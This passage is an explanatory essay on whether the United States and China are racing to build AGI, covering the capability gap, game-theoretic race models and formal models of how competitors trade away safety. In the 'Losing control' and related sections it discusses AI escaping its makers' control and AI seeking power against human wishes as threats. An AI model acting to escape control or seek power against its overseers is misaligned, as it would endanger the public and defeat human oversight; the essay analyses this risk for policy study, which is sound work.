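### How far behind China is

Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and the gap is small enough to worry people in Washington. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about four months. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the US government broadcaster VOA.

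A lag of four months means that the best open models can now do roughly what the best models of any kind could do four months ago. Epoch's figure compares open models with all models rather than China with the US, but it is a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. The real gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better model it hadn't released, and larger if American companies were still testing better models, as they usually are.

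The British figure covers a narrower skill: cyber tasks, such as finding a weakness in a computer system and breaking in. This skill matters a great deal to governments, but a model can be good at it and worse at other things, or the reverse. Both figures compare today's models with one another. Neither measures how close anybody is to AGI, which may require abilities that no current test covers.

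The gap in computing power looks much larger. Hannas and colleagues report that Wuhan's computing networks should have reached 30 exaflops in 2025, the highest concentration in any Chinese city. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so on the same assumption about arithmetic as before, the whole city would have had the power of about 30,000 H100 chips. The Memphis data centre alone started with more than three times as many.

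The government is also trying to get more out of existing chips, which suggests a shortage. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's forum, says planners want to send work to data centres with spare capacity, stop local officials from building unneeded ones, and persuade organisations to share equipment by using public cloud services. By her figures, about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing now happens in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

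China can be far behind in computing power but only a few months behind in the quality of its models partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. Once one company has shown that a method works, others can skip the experiments that failed. They can read the published research, hire people who know the field and study the leader's product. They can also work hard on efficiency, as DeepSeek did.

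The small gap between Chinese and American models is poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Good companies in a crowded market would try to stay close to the frontier even if their government had no interest in AGI. A larger gap would not prove that China lacked ambition either, since the government could badly want AGI but lack the chips to build it.

The gap still matters to people who fear a Chinese AGI. If Beijing did decide to race to build AGI, it would start only a few months behind. It could catch up before the US government noticed the change and decided how to respond.

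### What outsiders cannot see

China's top leaders make their most important decisions in private. Outsiders know that the Politburo discussed AI in April 2025 and roughly what Xi said, but not what its members thought about AGI or whether anyone asked for a secret programme afterwards. Hannas and colleagues warn that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI.

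Even public information is easy to misread. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that records how its AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute also claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American researchers would call this work an early form of AI improving itself, the process the dominance doctrine depends on. According to Qian, other Chinese companies see MiniMax as purely commercial, and neither organisation used that term. Analysts who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary would therefore have missed both.

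But the same facts don't show that Chinese labs are secretly trying to build AGI. Programmers are expensive, so a company that only wanted to sell software would also automate their work. The labs could be doing much of what an AGI project would do without anyone having decided to build AGI.

A full sprint would be difficult to hide. For China, Belfield's benchmark of 0.4% of GDP comes to about $80 billion a year, and data centres on that scale need land, power stations and enormous numbers of chips. Satellite photographs can show the buildings but not their purpose, because a cluster that trains AGI looks the same as one that runs chatbots for banks. The early stages of a programme might leave no trace visible from Washington, since they could involve only a decision by a few leaders, a small team and a reserved share of an existing data centre.

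This limits how much anyone should infer from not seeing a programme. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret programme at 10%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that China would look as it does now if the programme existed, and a 95% chance if it didn't. After looking at the evidence, she should still put the chance of a secret programme at about 9%. People who disagree about China's intentions have often read the same documents, and much of their disagreement comes from what they already believed about the Chinese government.

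If China's best labs all stopped releasing their models at about the same time, or their leading researchers stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence of a race to AGI, because it would be hard to explain by ordinary business reasons. The clearest sign would be the government taking scarce chips from profitable companies and giving them to a single laboratory, because that would sacrifice some of the economic growth that China's plans mostly aim for.

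## Why might two countries race when neither wants a race?

The American and Chinese governments can't see each other's plans, so each has to guess whether the other will race. Two governments in this position can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Simple game theory shows how this happens and helps explain why intelligent people disagree so strongly about whether America should race.

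### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself. A state that fears an attack buys weapons. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it buys some too, and the first state concludes it was right to worry. Both have spent a lot of money without becoming safer, although neither wanted to attack anyone.

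In 1978 Robert Jervis explained why this problem is much worse in some cases than in others. It depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending, because a state that can defend itself easily has less to fear from its neighbour's weapons. It also depends on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is only useful for defence, but an army can use tanks to defend a border or to cross it. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and nobody can tell what a weapon is for.

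AI could create a severe security dilemma if the dominance doctrine is right. A superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power would favour the attacker more than any earlier weapon, and the data centre that trained it might look like any other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That may be true of a dedicated government project, but American companies are trying to build AGI in the same data centres that serve their customers. If AI spreads gradually instead, the dilemma is much milder.

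### A worked example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them. The numbers are illustrative, and the other country faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Your country races** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

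If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Your country does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

If racing against a restrained rival is worth only 3, the example becomes an assurance game. Your country now prefers to hold back if the rival does, and to race if the rival races. What it should do depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. Call that probability p. On average, racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p and holding back is worth 4(1 − p), so racing is better when

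3(1 − p) + 2p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

The threshold is one third because one of the two possible mistakes is twice as bad as the other. A country that races against a restrained rival loses 1, getting 3 instead of 4. A country that holds back against a racing rival loses 2, getting 0 instead of 2. So a country should race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one third, even if it thinks the rival will probably hold back.

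Suppose both governments think there is a 40% chance that the other will race. Racing is then worth 2.6 to each on average and holding back is worth 2.4, so both race. Each soon discovers that the other is racing and concludes that its fears were justified. With the same payoffs, both would have held back if they had trusted each other a little more.

The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to keep a country from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma that evidence doesn't help, because a country that knows its rival is holding back still does better by racing. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever broke it.

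### When both countries could lose

In the previous table, mutual racing was worth 2, which assumes a race is wasteful but survivable. But two countries in a hurry might both lose control of the AI they build. Suppose this danger lowers the value of mutual racing to −5. The table below shows when a country should race in each of the four cases.

| Racing against a restrained rival | Mutual racing | When to race |
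|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Always |
| 3 | 2 | If p is above 1/3 |
| 5 | −5 | If p is below 1/6 |
| 3 | −5 | Never |

In the third case, fear of the rival has the opposite effect. A country that expects its rival to race should hold back, because 0 is better than −5. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The game is still dangerous, because each side gains by convincing the other that it will never back down, and both may succeed.

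But the last two cases depend on the assumption that a country that holds back gets 0 even if its rival races. If the rival loses control of a superintelligence, the country that held back suffers too, so holding back alone might be worth −4 or even −6. At −6, a country that expected its rival to race would do better to race as well.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to get superintelligence first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that everyone loses control of it. There is no such risk if a pausing country wins. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares some of the benefits. Losing control is worth −C to both countries, so if C is 5, losing control is five times as bad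 as winning safely is good.

For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, the model's formulas give these results:

- **If C is below about 1.6,** each country should race whatever the other does.
- **If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9,** each should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.
- **If C is above about 8.9,** each should pause whatever the other does.

The second threshold is so high because pausing alone gives little protection. About 82% of the time, a racing country beats an equally capable country that has paused, so the pause reduces the risk of losing control only from 15% to about 12%. It also lowers the pausing country's chance of winning safely from 42.5% to 18%. A government would therefore pause alone only if it greatly feared losing control.

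The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty about the technology doubles, so that a burst of speed has less effect on who wins, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead gives the two countries different incentives. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The country behind should race whatever the leader does, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Americans who oppose a pause often fear this outcome, in which the United States holds back and China rushes to overtake it.

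The model makes pausing look safer than it may be. Its "pause" is a period of slower, risk-free development, after which somebody still builds superintelligence and wins, but researchers might spend years on the control problem without solving it. The 15% figure is also a rough guess. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of some very bad outcome, but the surveys didn't measure how much of that risk a race would add.

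The choice of C depends on values as well as evidence. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test. Someone who agrees with him would give C a very high value. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. A government that considered Chinese domination as bad as extinction would set C at 0 in a winner-takes-all race. If the two countries were also evenly matched, racing would be that government's best choice under the model.

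Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause easier to agree on. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI. This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about governments, since Trump revoked the order.

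### What each number stands for

Most disagreements about racing concern one of the numbers in the worked example:

- **Racing against a restrained rival (5 or 3):** Would the winner gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and would it keep control of what it had built?
- **Mutual racing (2 or −5):** How likely is a race to end in war or in a loss of control?
- **Holding back against a racer (0):** How bad would it be to live with the rival's lead, and could a country that had fallen behind catch up?
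- **Mutual restraint (4):** Would both countries still get most of the benefits of AI, and would the restraint last?
- **The probability p:** How likely is the rival to race?

People who agree about China's intentions can still disagree about whether to race. Someone who thinks the winner will rule the world may want to race even if Beijing shows no interest in AGI. Others may want to hold back even if Beijing is racing, because they expect a race to end in disaster.

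### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, before arguing against it:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors don't will be able to dominate them.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
4. Some other country is racing or is likely to.

If all four are true, the strongest reason to race is that losing could be permanent. Dictatorships have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A government with superintelligence might not need them, and it could watch everyone all the time. Even a small chance of losing freedom forever could justify taking large risks to prevent it. This argument holds only if the lead lasts and an American victory would be much better than a Chinese one. Without a lasting lead, the loser could recover, as countries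 that industrialised late often did.

On this view, restraint by one country alone is especially foolish. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a proposed ban on superintelligence, arguing that a ban in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

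Even opponents of racing accept that it can be rational. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence and accept the 10% risk.

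The answer in this example would change if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, because holding back would then be safer. Racing would also be the worse choice if it raised other risks, such as war, by more than ten percentage points.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could also make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". At the most dangerous moment, the leader could use some of its lead to slow down and work on controlling its AI, but a country only a week ahead would have no time for this. He also thought a strong lead would let Washington negotiate an international safety regime on good terms.

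This argument assumes that the United States has a lead it can use for safety work. Chinese models are only months behind, which isn't much time to solve a hard scientific problem. But the United States has a much larger advantage in computing power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts that advantage at ten to one and growing. American companies could use some of their computing power for safety research and still have far more left than their Chinese competitors.

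They also have to be willing to do so. OpenAI can't easily use America's lead over China to slow down if Anthropic or Google would overtake it in the meantime. The US government could make all of them slow down together, but only if it wanted to. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A government that treats every month of its lead as vital to national security is also unlikely to give up several months.

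Another argument for speed is that researchers may need powerful AI to learn how to control it. They can study it directly, and it may eventually do much of the research itself. If so, slower AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Having more AIs do safety research at once could make up for some of the lost time, but countries in a race would be tempted to use those AIs to build the next model instead.

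Some people also want AGI sooner because it could cure diseases and make everyone richer. This is a real reason to go fast, since many people could die because of a delay. But it would apply equally if China didn't exist, and a cure would help patients whichever country found it.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes a race so dangerous that it defeats its own purpose. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman add that even the winner might lose its democracy.

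#### Losing the race

At most one country can win a race, and it may not be the one that started it. The United States is ahead, but a lead is hard to keep. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale. Only level five can stop the most determined attacks by a powerful state. A Chinese spy who copied a finished model could erase much of America's lead at little cost.

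They also question how far ahead a country would need to be to dominate its rival. Suppose AI improves through a long series of levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. If so, finishing first would be worth much less than supporters of racing think. The objection fails if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a lead of one level soon becomes a lead of fifteen.

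#### Starting a war

If superintelligence would let America disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop America from building it. Katzke and Futerman think that it might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or missiles, in the hope of keeping the war limited. They see three situations in which the United States could avoid this risk:

- **China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then it has no reason to race, and America has much less reason to race against it.
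- **America keeps its project secret.** This would be very difficult for a project that needed so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- **China thinks that it can win.** But then the race is close, and America has no spare time for safety.

Better security might even make an attack more likely. If China can't keep up by stealing American models, it may see force as its only option.

The argument depends on China believing that America is close to decisive power and that a limited attack could stop it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, especially when its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

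A race could also cause a war even if nobody builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles and aircraft but can't easily measure the military value of AI, so both sides might think they would win a war. AI might also help one side find the other's nuclear submarines, and the mere suspicion of this might lead governments to act too quickly in a crisis. These dangers don't depend on the dominance doctrine, so people who reject it should still take them seriously.

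#### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat every army in the world would be extraordinarily dangerous if its makers lost control of it. They also think loss of control is more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. If AI improved slowly, other countries would have time to catch up or intervene, so such an advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. That jump would leave researchers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

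This is a good argument against anyone who expects a sudden jump and still thinks control will be easy. But it shows only that the risk is higher than it would be with slow progress, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how high it is. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% can accept the argument and still want to race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that AI seeking power against human wishes is a serious threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all.

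Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving the control problem wouldn't make a race safe. AI that always obeyed its owners could still help a dictator or provoke a war. Companies and governments might also hand it more and more decisions because their competitors were doing so. Laws and institutions would have to deal with these problems, and faster computers don't speed up lawmaking or treaty negotiations much.

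#### Winning and losing democracy

Many Americans want to win the race so that democracy survives. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower other countries could also overpower Americans. Whoever controlled it, perhaps a company, a president or a small group of officials, could carry out a coup much more easily. A rushed and secret project would also give Congress and the public little chance to set limits beforehand.

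This makes winning less valuable, but not worthless. A country with courts, elections and a free press may have a better chance of controlling its own leaders than a country without them. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the United States stayed democratic. To show that victory isn't worth having, they would need to show that the United States probably wouldn't stay democratic.

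#### Would the rival race anyway?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the value of mutual racing because of its dangers. They then lower the value of racing alone until it equals the value of mutual restraint, which is 3. Racing is still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. Holding back becomes clearly worthwhile only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would make everyone safer. Racing is then the better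 choice only if the chance that the rival will race is above two thirds.

They warn that the order of their numbers matters rather than the exact values, so 89% and two thirds aren't estimates. But the jump between the two figures shows how much their case depends on cooperation working. If the two countries couldn't check each other's promises, mutual restraint might be worth less than 5, and racing would be harder to resist.

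Neither paper shows that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race. Racing is the better choice in that case by Katzke and Futerman's own numbers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position. They argue instead that no country is certain to race and that American restraint would make China less likely to race.

That reply matters because the earlier calculations treated p as fixed. Suppose the United States believes there is a 20% chance that China will race if America holds back and a 70% chance if America races. With the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.9. Holding back becomes the better choice, even though racing is better in that game against either choice the rival could make. This advantage disappears if China is just as likely to race either way.

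## How much safety do competitors give up in the formal models?

In the last section's games, each country either raced or held back. Real developers also decide how careful to be while they race, for instance how long to test a model before releasing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision, and much later work extends its model. In it, two bitter rivals can easily run a risk of disaster above 50%, and the risk is often higher when they know more about each other.

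### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, and the race ends.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

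Precautions slow a team down. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is large, the teams usually differ a lot in capability, and dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the winner depends on who takes the fewest precautions, and every team takes almost none.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds AI safely, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

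Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. They do this for three cases, where teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their budgets and staff but had little idea how hard AI was or which approach would work.

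All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- **Gain:** Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The gain is εse/µ.
- **Loss:** With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The loss is ε/n.

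If the gain is larger than the loss, every team cuts its safety further. They stop when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

Teams in the model choose complete safety if µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is at least the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety. When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80% risk. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

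### When teams know their strength

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, s is x/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2/3. Its safety therefore averages 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about its lead over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which means that s is larger than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

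s = Δ/e,

the highest level at which its rival has no reason to overtake it. (If its lead is greater than e, it can afford complete safety.)

The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, e = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **µ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **µ = 3, e = 1** | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

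These numbers help show what makes a race more or less dangerous, but they are not estimates of the risk from AI, since nobody knows the real value of µ.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

A team that doesn't know its strength has to choose one safety level that applies however strong it turns out to be. It stays fairly careful because it might be far ahead, and cutting corners would then be dangerous and pointless. Once it learns that it is weak, it knows that precautions would probably make it lose the race.

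When µ and e are both 1, even the strongest possible team doesn't make up for this by becoming more careful. If it knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same as when it knew nothing about capabilities. Weaker teams have cut their precautions and come closer to catching it, so taking more precautions would put its lead at risk.

When every team's capability is public, a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead is safer than it would be without that information, and one with a smaller lead is less safe. The lead is smaller than 0.5 in three quarters of races, so the average risk rises. If the teams are exactly level, they take no precautions.

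In Armstrong and colleagues' table, complete ignorance is never riskier than the alternatives, but making private information public can either lower or raise the risk. It lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42 when e is 0.5, and doubles it when µ is 3. Their abstract's claim that the danger increases the more the teams know is therefore too simple. With private information, a very reckless winner must be weak, so every team must have been weak, and this quickly becomes rare as µ grows. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the two best teams are close, which remains fairly common.

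The United States and China can't go back to complete ignorance, because their companies release models that anyone can test. The main thing they can still hide is the strength of unreleased models, so the comparison between private and public information matters more for them.

### What a false belief does

Armstrong and colleagues don't model mistaken beliefs, but we can apply their formula for public information to one. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. It should choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. It gains nothing from the added risk, because with a lead of 0.6 it would have won at the higher safety level even if its rival had dropped every precaution.

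Overconfidence is dangerous too. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead but thinks it is 0.6 ahead, and chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rival that noticed the mistake could set its safety level just below 0.1 and win. The risk of disaster would then be about 90%, instead of the 50% it would have been if the leader had judged its lead correctly.

A government unsure of its lead therefore has a selfish reason to assume that its rival is close. Underestimating its lead by 0.1 raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, while overestimating it by 0.1 loses the race. But a government that assumes its rival is close will often take more risk with its own technology than it needs to, and large underestimates of its lead are the most dangerous errors in this example.

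### Races that depend on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes finds the answer first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries. A country that is ahead by d, after subtracting safety from capability, wins with probability

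1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results approach those of the older model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues found that greater uncertainty about the technology made a pause easier to justify.

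Luck also changes the effect of information. Making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the switch comes when m is about 6. When capabilities are public, close races are the most dangerous, but luck greatly weakens the reason to cut corners in them. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak countries that don't know how they compare with their rivals. As luck grows, these countries also become more careful, but more slowly.

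What countries believe about the technology can therefore matter as much as what they believe about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the risk. Their example, excitement about large language models, looks less convincing after the progress since then, but the general point still holds. A government that thinks AGI only needs a bigger data centre will see the race as more decisive than one that thinks it needs several scientific breakthroughs.

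They also find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This result depends on their assumption that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, which may not be true of China.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two countries. In every period, each country can wait, deploy the most capable version of a technology that it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both countries learn over time, and a country that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk. A disaster is worse for both countries than losing the race.

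In this model, safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster. Suppose one country is a step ahead, enmity is 0.3, and deploying the most capable version causes a disaster 22% of the time. With the other numbers taken from one of the paper's examples, both countries can find it best to wait and, if the country behind catches up, to use only the safer version. The overall risk of disaster is then about 4%. If researchers reduce the danger of the most capable version from 22% to 16%, both countries deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17%.

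Economists call this risk compensation: people take more risks when each risk becomes less dangerous. Safety research is still not a bad idea in general, because once both countries are deploying their most capable versions anyway, every further improvement reduces the risk. Countries reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more reliably useful between bitter rivals. The greater worry is that a modest improvement will lead cautious countries to stop waiting.

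Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie can be safer than a small gap, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' older model finds a tie most dangerous when capabilities are public. A country that is slightly behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. This makes a tie safer if enmity is high and the country behind has a decent chance of winning with the technology it has. A country that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is often the safest situation.

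China has good AI models but too few advanced chips, so if it wanted to win a race to AGI, it would look more like the country that is tempted to gamble than the one that gives up.

### When reckless strategies spread

Competitors don't always calculate their best move, and many copy whoever is doing well. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) therefore use an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread. They ask when everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, and when careful behaviour would spread without help. There is a case for regulation when careful behaviour would make everyone better off but wouldn't spread by itself.

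*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later paper by Domingos and Han, describes a game in which two companies race for a prize of 100. In each round, each company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins the prize. A company that has chosen Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings.

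The table gives a company's average payoff when each company makes the same choice in every round, using figures from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Here p is the chance that an always-unsafe company suffers a setback.

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

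The result depends on p:

- **Below about 0.13,** both companies earn more if both are unsafe.
- **Between about 0.13 and 0.52,** both would earn more if both were safe, but each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does.
- **Between about 0.52 and 0.92,** each should do what the other does.
- **Above about 0.92,** each should be safe whatever the other does.

Regulation would help these companies most when p is between 0.13 and 0.52. Below 0.13 it would only cost them money. But in this game a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. If an accident could also harm the public, a government would have reason to regulate at lower levels of risk.

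*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a related model of companies with unequal influence, in which the behaviour that is best for everyone also depends on how long the race lasts.

In the 2026 experiment, falling behind in the game led players to develop unsafely. This fits the idea that a frustrated country will gamble to catch up, but a game with small stakes is weak evidence about governments.

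### When rivals can respond to each other

Whether restraint is possible in a model depends heavily on which losses the model includes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability growth, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the payoff leaves out the harm from a disaster, so the model comes very close to assuming this result.

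Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include that cost in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Nothing goes wrong while the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once the AI goes beyond that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

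Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on how often disasters strike in a race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single rate:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β),** racing is an equilibrium and permanently keeping pace with safety research isn't.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,** both are equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α,** keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

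With α at 2 and β at 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at 90% of that speed. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that slows down to match it gives up less growth.

A low disaster rate therefore makes restraint harder, but in this model two firms that race forever will still eventually have a disaster. They race anyway because they care more about profits now than profits later.

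Restraint also requires a firm that is ahead to slow down and let the other catch up before both move forward together. For the United States, that would mean giving up its lead over China. Fudenberg and Koh show that the leader can benefit from this if the risk is high enough, but that it prefers to keep racing if safety research is too far behind.

Here, information about rivals makes the race safer. If firms can hide new models for a while, one can build a lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use that information to punish a broken promise. Inspections that let a country see what its rival is doing can make an agreement possible, but they would often also reveal the rival's strength, which can make the country more reckless.

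Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which a firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of the odds they give to this suspicion. If those odds fall to a tenth of their previous level, the chance of an endless race falls to roughly a hundredth of its previous level.

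Countries can also disagree about whose AI would be safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls one result of this disagreement the "Saviour's Trap". A developer that believes its own AI would be less dangerous than its rival's has an extra reason to finish first. If it is right, its victory may reduce the risk. But both sides can believe this at once, and then both hurry.

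### What the models leave out

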